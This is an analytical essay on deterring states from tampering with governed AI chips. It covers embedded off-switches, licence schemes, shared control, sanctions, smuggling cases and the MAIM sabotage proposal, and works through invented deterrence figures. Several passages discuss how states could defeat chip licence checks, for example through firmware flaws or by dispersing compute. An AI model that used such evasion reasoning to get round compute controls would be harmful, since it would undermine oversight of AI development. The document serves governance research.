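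The sensors need a battery so that nobody can defeat them by unplugging the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests avoiding the battery by deriving the device's key from physical measurements of the enclosure, so that breaking the enclosure would also destroy the key.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a later paper by Petrie, proposes security blocks that would replace the single licence check in firmware with thousands of separate ones.

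Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority. The authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation and returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. When the allowance runs out, the block stops performing some simple but essential task, such as directing data around the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The main version of the block stores no secrets, so an attacker can't steal a key from the chip.

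The blocks would take up little space. Each block's signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Fitting them into a chip's layout would be harder. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work.

The design has not been built. Ansari classes it among mechanisms that still need research and development, and notes that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof barrier around them. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret non-state project with about $1 billion to spend, and treats a state openly trying to unlock its chips as the "ambitious" case. The design is therefore weaker evidence about such a state, which is the adversary that matters most here.

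### Denial or punishment?

The table applies the distinction between denial and punishment to the different ways a chip can stop.

| What happens | Chips that stop | Kind of deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a chip and it disables itself | The opened chip | Denial |
| A smuggled chip's licence runs out | The smuggled chip | Denial |
| An authority withholds licences because the state opened other chips | The state's untouched chips | Punishment |
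| An authority withholds an update from everyone | All chips that need the update | Punishment, with harm to bystanders |

If chips that the state has not tampered with are switched off as a penalty, the lost computing power counts towards S in the decision rule. The threat therefore deters the state only if it expects others to catch it and respond.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents licences as a "pause button" for halting large-scale AI development in an emergency. A pause would stop everyone's chips whether or not anyone had broken a rule, so it is a form of capability denial rather than deterrence.

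### Does automatic action make the threat more credible?

A government has to decide to impose sanctions and accept the consequences, and it may back down. Licences reverse the default, because the chips stop working unless someone signs a new licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners could receive new licences only if auditors have evidence of compliance.

Being able to switch off delivered chips could raise r, the chance that others carry out their threat. In the earlier worked example, a state expected to gain $7 billion from tampering and had a 50% chance of getting caught. If r rose from 30% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from $47 billion to about $16 billion.

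But an automatic system can't distinguish tampering from a broken cable. The location check in the earlier example produced 990 false alarms from 100,000 chips. If a single alarm were enough to stop all of a state's chips, every large owner would soon have all its chips shut off. A higher threshold would make false shutdowns less likely, but it would also let a state open a few chips without triggering the penalty.

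Suppose that officials who review each case wrongly accuse a compliant state 10% of the time, and an automatic system does so 20% of the time. Automation makes the threat more credible, so the automatic system still needs a smaller penalty to deter the state, $26 billion compared with $58 billion. But a compliant state's chance of suffering the penalty rises from 3% to 18%, and its expected loss rises from about $1.8 billion to $4.7 billion, which makes the chips less attractive to honest buyers.

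Withholding a licence by mistake does less damage than making a chip destroy itself by mistake, because the authority can issue a new licence the same day. Being reversible also makes this penalty useful for compellence. The authority could offer to restore a state's untouched chips once the state hands over the ones it opened, and the state would quickly see whether the authority kept its word.

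Officials could also review each shutdown before it takes effect. This would catch some false alarms, but a violator could hope to talk the officials out of the shutdown, so r would fall again.

### A state that has opened all its chips

An authority can switch off only chips whose shutdown mechanism still works. As a state defeats the mechanism in more chips, it gains more from tampering and the authority has fewer chips left to switch off.

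In this invented example, a state owns 100,000 governed chips. Each is worth $50,000 to the state in permitted use, and opening one adds $20,000 after costs.

| Chips opened | Gain from opening them | Loss if all the others stop | Chance of the penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 million | $4.95 billion | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | $200 million | $4.5 billion | 4.4% |
| 50,000 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | 40% |
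| 90,000 | $1.8 billion | $0.5 billion | Even certainty is not enough |
| 100,000 | $2 billion | None | Even certainty is not enough |

This penalty alone can't deter the state once it can open more than about 71,000 chips before anyone responds, so the penalty depends on hardening that slows the work. If 100 teams each open one chip a day and inspectors notice after 100 days, the state has opened 10,000 chips and the other 90,000 can still be disabled. Licences that last another 30 days would let it open 3,000 more. But a firmware flaw that unlocks every chip at once would leave nothing to disable.

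Such a flaw could turn the penalty against the states that meant to impose it. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had freed its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the next update. To prevent this, they suggest letting some fraction of the signatories extend the life of the current firmware. If that fraction is small, though, a state could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

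### The kill-switch dispute

States may also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government can switch off. China showed this concern in late July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents from Nvidia about alleged vulnerabilities in its H20 chip, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in a company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber was also addressing American policymakers who wanted to require such controls, and he compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) notes that Reber used to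 work on cybersecurity for the US government and that the company was trying to reassure both regulators and the public.

Reber argues mainly that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence.

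Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about central keys is a good one. A thief who stole the signing keys could issue licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable the chips that depend on them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and signatures from several parties. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it.

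The comparison is weaker in other ways. The Clipper Chip was designed to give officials access to private messages, whereas a licence only has to control whether a chip runs. Nvidia also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but a licence system could be public and open to audit. That wouldn't satisfy Beijing, though, because a licensed chip would still have the kind of off-switch that Chinese regulators suspected was hidden in the H20.

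### Location checks are not off-switches

Since then, Nvidia has accepted more monitoring but not remote disabling. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that the company again denied having a kill switch when it introduced its location software in December 2025.

Reber's post defended optional software that the user controls. Nvidia has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds, which weakens one of the post's distinctions, but the tool still only reports on chips. Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances was also about tracking, so it isn't evidence that the company would accept an off-switch.

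A location check leaves others to decide what to do, whereas a location restriction stops the chip if it can't confirm it is in a permitted place. Petrie and colleagues point out that a restriction gives power to whoever runs the trusted servers, who could disable a particular chip by refusing to answer it. To limit this power, chips could hide their identity when they contact the servers, or accept answers from servers in several countries.

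A buyer might accept location checks but worry that a later firmware update could turn them into restrictions. Public rules on who can approve updates would help, but a promise from the manufacturer probably wouldn't be enough.

### Who should control the switch?

One reply to the political objection is to share control among several states. Petrie and colleagues describe systems that accept a licence from any one government in a group, and others that require signatures from a majority or all of the group.

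The table compares these rules for five governments, assuming that each independently refuses a licence to a compliant state 10% of the time and to a violator 90% of the time. In the last column, the violator is one of the five and always signs its own licence.

| Signatures needed | Compliant outsider loses its chips | Violating outsider loses its chips | Violating member loses its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
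| Any one | 0.001% | 59% | 0% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 99% | 95% |
| All five | 41% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Aarne and Petrie prefer a form of the first rule to protect against abuse, since a state loses its chips only if every major power refuses to license them. But a major power could always license its own chips, so the rule would not deter the states most capable of violations. A thief would also need only one government's key to license chips.

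A majority rule looks much better in the table, but governments don't decide independently. Three allies could disable a rival's chips for reasons unrelated to AI. A major power would probably demand enough votes to protect itself, which would bring back the problem with the first rule. Shared control is therefore more promising for deterring smaller states than for deterring the powers that run the system.

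Another reply is to guarantee some minimum uses. A chip whose licence or rules had expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset, a short list of computations it always allows. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing small clusters with limited outside connections, and approved tasks such as running a model the authorities consider safe. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model while the state lost the ability to train new models.

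Guaranteeing some uses makes the penalty smaller. If the guaranteed uses preserved $30,000 of each chip's $50,000 value in the example above, the state could no longer be deterred after opening 50,000 chips, instead of 71,000. But governments may be more willing to impose a penalty that spares hospitals, so r could rise. The technical problem is harder, because it's difficult to make owners update a baseline ruleset. A loophole in it could stay open for the life of the chip, and a model that looked safe when the authorities approved it might later turn out to be dangerous.

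The most modest proposal is Aarne and Petrie's suggestion to withhold licences only from registered chips that a state has reported lost, as a way to rebuild confidence after the loss. An honest owner loses nothing because it no longer has the chips, but a state that has hidden them can't use them without breaking them open. This is denial rather than punishment, so it avoids most of the political objection but adds little to S.

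Other states would also want proof that the government concerned hadn't secretly licensed the missing chips. Petrie and colleagues note that proving a licence exists is much easier than proving it doesn't. Requiring a foreign signature on every licence would solve this problem, but the state would have to agree to let foreigners decide whether its chips run.

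## Would sanctions and prosecutions deter tampering?

Once a state has defeated the licence checks in all its chips, nobody can switch the chips off. But other governments can still restrict its trade, freeze its money abroad and prosecute the people who help it, because these penalties don't depend on anything inside the chips.

### Whom can each penalty reach?

An entity listing puts a company on an export blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods. An asset freeze blocks the target from using any money and property it holds within a government's reach. Under secondary sanctions, third parties that deal with the target, such as foreign banks, risk losing access to the American market or to dollar payments. Regulators can also fine companies, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

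| Target | Most useful penalties | Why they might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers and resellers | Criminal charges, seizure of chips and money | Some live in countries that won't extradite them |
| Data-centre operators | Fines, entity listings | An operator can reopen under another name |
| Firms that service altered chips | Entity listings, secondary sanctions | A firm that trades only at home has little to lose |
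| The state behind them | Asset freezes, trade and financial sanctions | It can retaliate, and may value the chips more |

Courts generally can't try a foreign state for a crime, and a state won't hand over engineers who opened chips on its orders. Even resellers can escape prosecution. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China.

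Companies can also get around a blacklist. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, but *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites allegations that Huawei has since obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

The United States has also started to threaten the countries that chips pass through. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing power, warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. Singapore's government replied that it doesn't condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The threat has a good chance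 of working in Singapore, since a trading hub would lose far more from these penalties than it gains from a few smugglers.

### American cases in 2025 and 2026

No government has yet prosecuted anyone for tampering with a fully governed chip, so smuggling cases are the closest evidence. The table also includes two settlements over chip-making technology.

| Case | Goods | What followed |
|---|---|---|
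| Super Micro staff and contractor | About $2.5 billion of AI technology | Three people charged; one has pleaded guilty |
| Greg Lui | Over $300 million of servers | Arrest in October 2026 |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips | Four arrests in November 2025 |
| Applied Materials | $126 million of chip-making equipment | $252 million penalty in February 2026 |
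| Cadence | Chip design technology | $95 million to the Commerce Department, plus Justice Department fines, in July 2025 |

Super Micro, an American server maker, is not a defendant. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the alleged scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, in March 2026. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant is still at large in Taiwan. The court will sentence Sun in September 2027, almost four years after the scheme began.

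The case also shows how an inspection can fail. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China.

In the Hao Global case, the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, received more than $50 million from China, according to The Dallas Express. The authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash, about a third of the chips' value, and Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison. Sentences can be much shorter than the maximum. The Department of Justice gives a maximum of 20 years for conspiring to violate the export-control law, but *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China.

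The US government also sent a mixed signal. According to The Wire China, officials announced the Hao Global case in December 2025, on the same day President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, so a smuggler could reasonably conclude that the government might soon allow the kind of sale it was prosecuting.

The two settlements that Fortune (2026) describes are more encouraging. Applied Materials paid twice the value of the equipment it had shipped. Large companies like these can pay such a fine and want to keep trading in the United States, so they have good reason to take the threat of punishment seriously. Prosecutions and settlements also involve only those whom the law failed to deter, and nobody knows how many companies turned down a suspicious order.

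### How likely are smugglers to get caught?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that smugglers had taken computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. This would be about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. One adds up the cases in indictments and news reports, discounts them for errors and failed shipments, and scales the total up for unnoticed cases, which gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gives about 700,000. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. But Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

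Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap could have other causes, but it makes a very low estimate of smuggling harder to believe.

Publicly alleged cases account for about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 43% of the central estimate. This share is not a reliable measure of a smuggler's chance of getting caught, because two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the 282,000, and the Megaspeed case may not involve smuggling at all. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000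 of its 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed, but the Justice Department is still investigating.

Without Megaspeed, the known cases come to 171,000 H100-equivalents, or 26% of the central estimate. This is close to Epoch AI's median assumption of a 25% detection rate, with a range of 10% to 80%. But Epoch AI based that assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the best available figure for q, the chance of detection and attribution, is an informed guess.

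A 25% chance of detection may not be enough to deter smuggling, given the profits. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and sells them for $150 million. If the fine is twice the purchase price, as it was for Applied Materials, the smuggler can expect to lose money only if the chance of paying it exceeds 25%. If the servers sell for $200 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. Many detected cases never lead to a fine, and a small trading company probably couldn't pay $200 million. Prison is a more serious threat to such smugglers, if they live where police can arrest them.

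Punishment also comes late. Lui's alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, about two years before his arrest, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026).

The buyer in that case may have been a state. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government, but the announced charges are against Lui. If a state expects others to punish only its suppliers, then r, the chance that they carry out a threat against the state itself, is close to zero. With a 25% chance of detection and a 2% chance of retaliation, deterring the state in the earlier $7 billion example would require a $1.4 trillion penalty.

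### How often do sanctions change a state's behaviour?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, is the most widely cited study of sanctions against states. Its 1990 edition covered 115 cases since the First World War and counted 40 of them, about a third, as successes. The study scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the case as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more.

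In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, or 4% of all cases. Of the other 35, he concluded that 18 were settled by military force, eight never produced the demanded concession, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear.

The two studies differ mostly because they asked different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped, so a case could count as a success even if the target was also under military pressure. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force. Elliott replied in 1998 that governments usually combine sanctions with other measures, so it makes little sense to require sanctions to work alone. That is a fair defence of sanctions as a policy, but Pape's question is more relevant to chips, at least if the aim is to deter a nuclear-armed rival without threatening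 force.

Sanctions also succeed more often when the demand is modest. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covered 204 cases and again found that about a third succeeded. The rate was 51% for modest policy changes, but about 30% for major ones and for attempts to weaken a country's military. Asking a state to give up a large stock of AI chips would be a major demand.

These studies mainly cover sanctions that governments imposed, which is compellence in Schelling's terms, so they can miss targets that gave in when threatened. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner found that threats led to concessions more often than imposed sanctions did. One reason is that a target that fears sanctions more than it values the disputed policy will usually back down early, so governments impose sanctions mostly on the most stubborn targets. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi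 (2014) assembled 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that were never carried out, so that researchers could study both stages. But many of these cases are trade disputes between friendly countries, where the target loses little by backing down.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) offers a closer parallel because it studies states that might want nuclear weapons. Miller argues that sanctions have failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible. The states they deterred depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection. For chips, this suggests announcing the penalty before a state starts tampering, and expecting it to work mainly on states that depend on whoever makes the threat.

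### Why rivals concede least

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner explains why sanctions work least well against the countries most likely to face them. He argues that when the two sides expect more conflict, the target worries that giving in will weaken it in the next dispute and that a reputation for giving in will invite further demands. An ally worries much less about either.

Suppose sanctions would cost a state $30 billion, and giving up its opened chips would cost it $20 billion. An ally of the sanctioning country would give up the chips. A rival might expect the concession to cost it another $25 billion in later disputes, for a total of $45 billion, and would then accept the sanctions instead.

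The expectation of conflict has the opposite effect on the country imposing the sanctions, which is more willing to bear their cost if they also weaken a rival, but hesitates to damage its relations with an ally. Governments are therefore most willing to sanction rivals, against whom sanctions achieve least. Drezner's cases include American efforts to stop nuclear programmes in both Koreas. South Korea, which relied on the United States for its defence, gave in to American pressure in the 1970s. North Korea held out for much longer, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its programme in return for substantial benefits.

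This argument applies well to AI computing power. A state that gives up computing power falls behind in developing technology that could decide later disputes, so the concession weakens its future bargaining position. A state that sees computing power as vital would probably behave more like North Korea than South Korea.

Deterrence avoids part of this problem. A state that never opens its chips doesn't have to back down in public, so complying does little damage to its reputation. It still gives up computing power, and will resent this more if it believes its rival is cheating. Mutual restraint with good verification would reduce that suspicion, while a demand that only one side comply would increase it.

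Even very large sanctions can fail to deter a state that cares enough about its goal. Western governments publicly threatened Russia with severe sanctions before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia invaded anyway, and those governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves without ending the war. China would be harder to punish than Russia, since it trades far more with the countries that would impose the sanctions and has already used its control of rare earths to retaliate. The threat of sanctions is more believable against smaller states. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that economic pressure, diplomacy or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refused to have their AI chips tracked, but not if those states had acquired too many untracked chips.

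### Can pressure on intermediaries work as denial?

Prosecutions can still affect a state that nobody can punish. If smugglers expect prison, they will charge more or stop selling, which raises K, the state's cost of getting what it wants. Prison is a punishment for the smuggler, but the higher price is deterrence by denial for the state. Seizing the chips before they arrive is capability denial.

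Secondary sanctions can have the same effect. In December 2023 the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Several Chinese banks then restricted payments from Russia, even though China's government opposed the sanctions. The banks had a lot of dollar business to protect and little to gain from any one Russian customer. Russian importers found other channels, but these were slower and more expensive.

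The price of smuggled chips gives a rough idea of how much this costs a buyer. At Epoch AI's markup of 50% to 100%, chips that normally cost $5 billion would cost a state $7.5 billion to $10 billion, though some of that markup reflects scarcity rather than the risk of arrest. In the earlier example, if the chance of success stayed at 80%, K would have to rise from $1 billion to $8 billion to deter a state that values the computing power at $10 billion, and to $80 billion if the state values it at $100 billion. Higher smuggling costs could therefore deter an ordinary company or a state with a moderate interest in AI, but would hardly affect a state that considers the chips vital.

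Limiting the number of smuggled chips may work better than raising their price. If Super Micro and Megaspeed account for most of the known smuggling, closing a few large channels could remove more chips than small sellers could quickly replace. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several major operations may already be reducing the flow. But large schemes may just be easier to discover, and a state could help new ones start. CSIS argued in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security lacked the scale and tools to monitor chips across global supply chains.

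Tougher enforcement can also push the trade towards people who keep fewer records. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply-chain records that governments would use to find them. Inspectors under a later agreement between states would then have to start by locating the chips that earlier enforcement had pushed into unrecorded trade.

Tampering gives enforcers fewer intermediaries to target than smuggling does. A state that smuggles chips needs sellers, shippers and banks abroad, but one that opens chips it already owns can use its own engineers and laboratories. It may still need foreign equipment, replacement parts or inside information from the manufacturer. Entity listings and criminal charges could make these harder to get, especially if the state wants to open 100,000 chips. These penalties would matter much less to a state that needs to open only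 one chip or has found a firmware flaw.

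## Would the threat of sabotage deter a state's AI project?

A state that can live with sanctions and has freed all its chips from outside control could still lose the chips to sabotage. Other governments could corrupt its software, cut off its power or destroy its data centres. Unlike sanctions, sabotage doesn't require the target to give in, which rivals hate to do.

### How MAIM works

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The first state to build it might be able to dominate every other state if it kept control of the AI, and would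 put everyone in danger if it lost control. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and think states that foresee this will hold back.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with its own. But under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival attacks anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

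The trigger for a response is a project that could upset the balance of power. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder responses gives the targeted state a chance to stop its project.

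Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other, accept inspections and build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states not to fortify their projects, since a project that nobody can sabotage would alarm everyone else. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that states must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time a state needs to move secretly from permitted to dangerous AI. States could lengthen this time by dismantling data centres, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty.

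*Superintelligence Strategy* presents chip security features mostly as a means of capability denial. Hendrycks and Khoja also give them a role in deterrence, suggesting that location verification and data-centre inspections could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. Governed chips would then help states detect a violation, and sabotage would be one way to respond.

### When is sabotage denial, and when is it punishment?

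Sabotage is denial insofar as it takes away what the state gained by breaking the rules, and any destruction beyond that is punishment.

| Attack on a state that has opened its chips | What it denies | What it adds as punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a forbidden training run | Some weeks or months of progress | Very little |
| Disabling the data centre that holds the opened chips | Further use of those chips | Loss of permitted work at the same site |
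| Cutting off a whole region's power | Further use of any chips there | Harm to homes, hospitals and businesses |
| Attacking ports or military bases | Nothing | All of the harm |

Whether sabotage works by denial or punishment also depends on its timing. Destroying a data centre halfway through a forbidden training run prevents the state from finishing the model, but destroying it a month after the run ends mostly punishes the state, which still has the model. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. A late attack would still limit how many copies the state could run.

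The decision rule can include both effects. Let x be the chance that sabotage takes place (q·r in the original rule), and d the share of the computing power's value that it removes. The state tampers if

p·V·(1 − x·d) − K > x·S

where S now covers only the harm beyond the lost gain.

In the earlier example, a state values the computing power at $10 billion and faces a 15% chance of a response. If that response is sabotage that removes the entire gain and does no other harm, the state's expected profit falls only from $7 billion to $5.8 billion. The chance of sabotage would have to reach 87.5% to deter the state, or almost 99% if it values the computing power at $100 billion. If sabotage removes only half the gain, even certain sabotage would not deter the state at either valuation.

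The thresholds are so high because a state that tampers and then loses everything it gained is worse off by only the $1 billion it spent on breaking the chips. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a similar objection to MAIM. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as it would if rivals destroyed the project, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

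*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting frontier AI development, concludes that the threat would need to include broader punishment, which would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. It also suggests that sabotage could deter more than such calculations imply, because cautious leaders may dislike a high chance of losing a huge investment.

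Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the state goes ahead. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods. This is a reasonable argument for using sabotage to slow a rival, but a weaker one for using it as a deterrent. In the $10 billion example, a 15% chance of losing the whole gain would deter the state only if its costs, including protection, rose from $1 billion to $6.8 billion.

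### What could sabotage do about unlocked chips?

Remote disabling stops working once a state has opened all its chips, but an attack on the building that houses them doesn't depend on any mechanism inside the chips. In the earlier example of a state with 100,000 governed chips, opening them all would gain the state $2 billion.

If the state keeps these chips in five equal data centres, each centre it loses costs it $1 billion worth of permitted use and $400 million of the gain from tampering.

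| Data centres destroyed | Loss | Chance of the attack needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4 billion | Even certainty is not enough |
| 2 | $2.8 billion | 71% |
| 3 | $4.2 billion | 48% |
| 4 | $5.6 billion | 36% |
| 5 | $7 billion | 29% |

Most of this loss is punishment, since $5 billion of the $7 billion comes from work that the rules allowed. The table leaves out deaths, the cost of the buildings and any retaliation by the state. An attacker who could reach only one site would have to threaten something else as well.

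Sabotage is much less useful against a state that opened a single chip to extract a model. By the time anyone noticed, the model could be on ordinary chips elsewhere, and nobody would know which building to attack.

Some sabotage also fails to deter because the target doesn't recognise it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if a state can't tell who sabotaged its project, since the risk of sabotage alone should discourage the state. That is true if the state knows it was sabotaged. If it thinks its training run failed because of bad hardware, it loses some progress but learns nothing about the risk of trying again. Covert sabotage can therefore set a project back without deterring the state from trying again, unless the attacker warned the state beforehand or hints at its responsibility afterwards.

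### Would others notice in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress towards superintelligence is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. According to MIRI, even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, perhaps from stolen documents.

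Hendrycks and Khoja think that spying on AI companies is fairly easy because most of them have poor security. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that reached a similar conclusion about American data centres. But weak security also helps thieves. Barnett and Scher point out that a project's defences would have to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but poor enough to let rival states spy on it, and it isn't obvious that such a level exists.

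Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. MIRI adds that an intelligence recursion is a very late point to intervene and could move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

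Vagueness probably helps deter acts that everyone already considers extreme, such as shutting down a country's power grid. But training a somewhat better AI model is an ordinary commercial activity, so a state might not know that it had crossed a line.

Governed chips would make both problems easier to solve. A seal is either broken or intact, and inspectors can check it without understanding a model. MIRI recommends earlier and more visible red lines, such as limits on advanced chip factories or on how much computing power a state can concentrate in one place. A rule against opening chips would fit this approach. It would also avoid what MIRI sees as a circular argument in MAIM, under which states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to make the threat. States that had already agreed to governed chips would have some inspections from the start.

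A broken seal shows that someone tampered with a chip, but not that the state is building anything dangerous, and few governments would bomb a data centre over a hundred opened chips. States would need to set a threshold for violations serious enough to justify an attack, and a violator could then stay just below it. States could use milder penalties for small violations and keep the threat of sabotage for large ones.

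Hardening also affects how much time others have to respond. In an invented example, a state needs 10,000 opened chips for a 90-day training run, and others discover the tampering on day 60.

| How the state opens its chips | Chips ready | Model finished | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically, 100 a day | Day 100 | Day 190 | 130 days |
| All at once, through a firmware flaw | Day 1 | Day 91 | 31 days |

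In 130 days, governments could confirm the evidence, warn the state and try milder measures first, but in 31 days they might have to choose between attacking on uncertain evidence and giving up effective denial. Good hardening therefore makes a threat of sabotage safer as well as more effective, because it gives governments time to escalate gradually.

### Could the state hide its chips or spread them out?

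*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that frontier AI needs huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that a state trying to protect them would fall behind in the race. Wildeford and Delaney expect dispersal to get easier, and say that developers could train one model across many sites or build hardened facilities. In 2026 Barnett observed that leading AI companies were still publishing research on efficient training across separate locations.

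Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not have to hit them all, because frontier training still takes place in relatively few large data centres. But his argument becomes stronger as training spreads across more sites.

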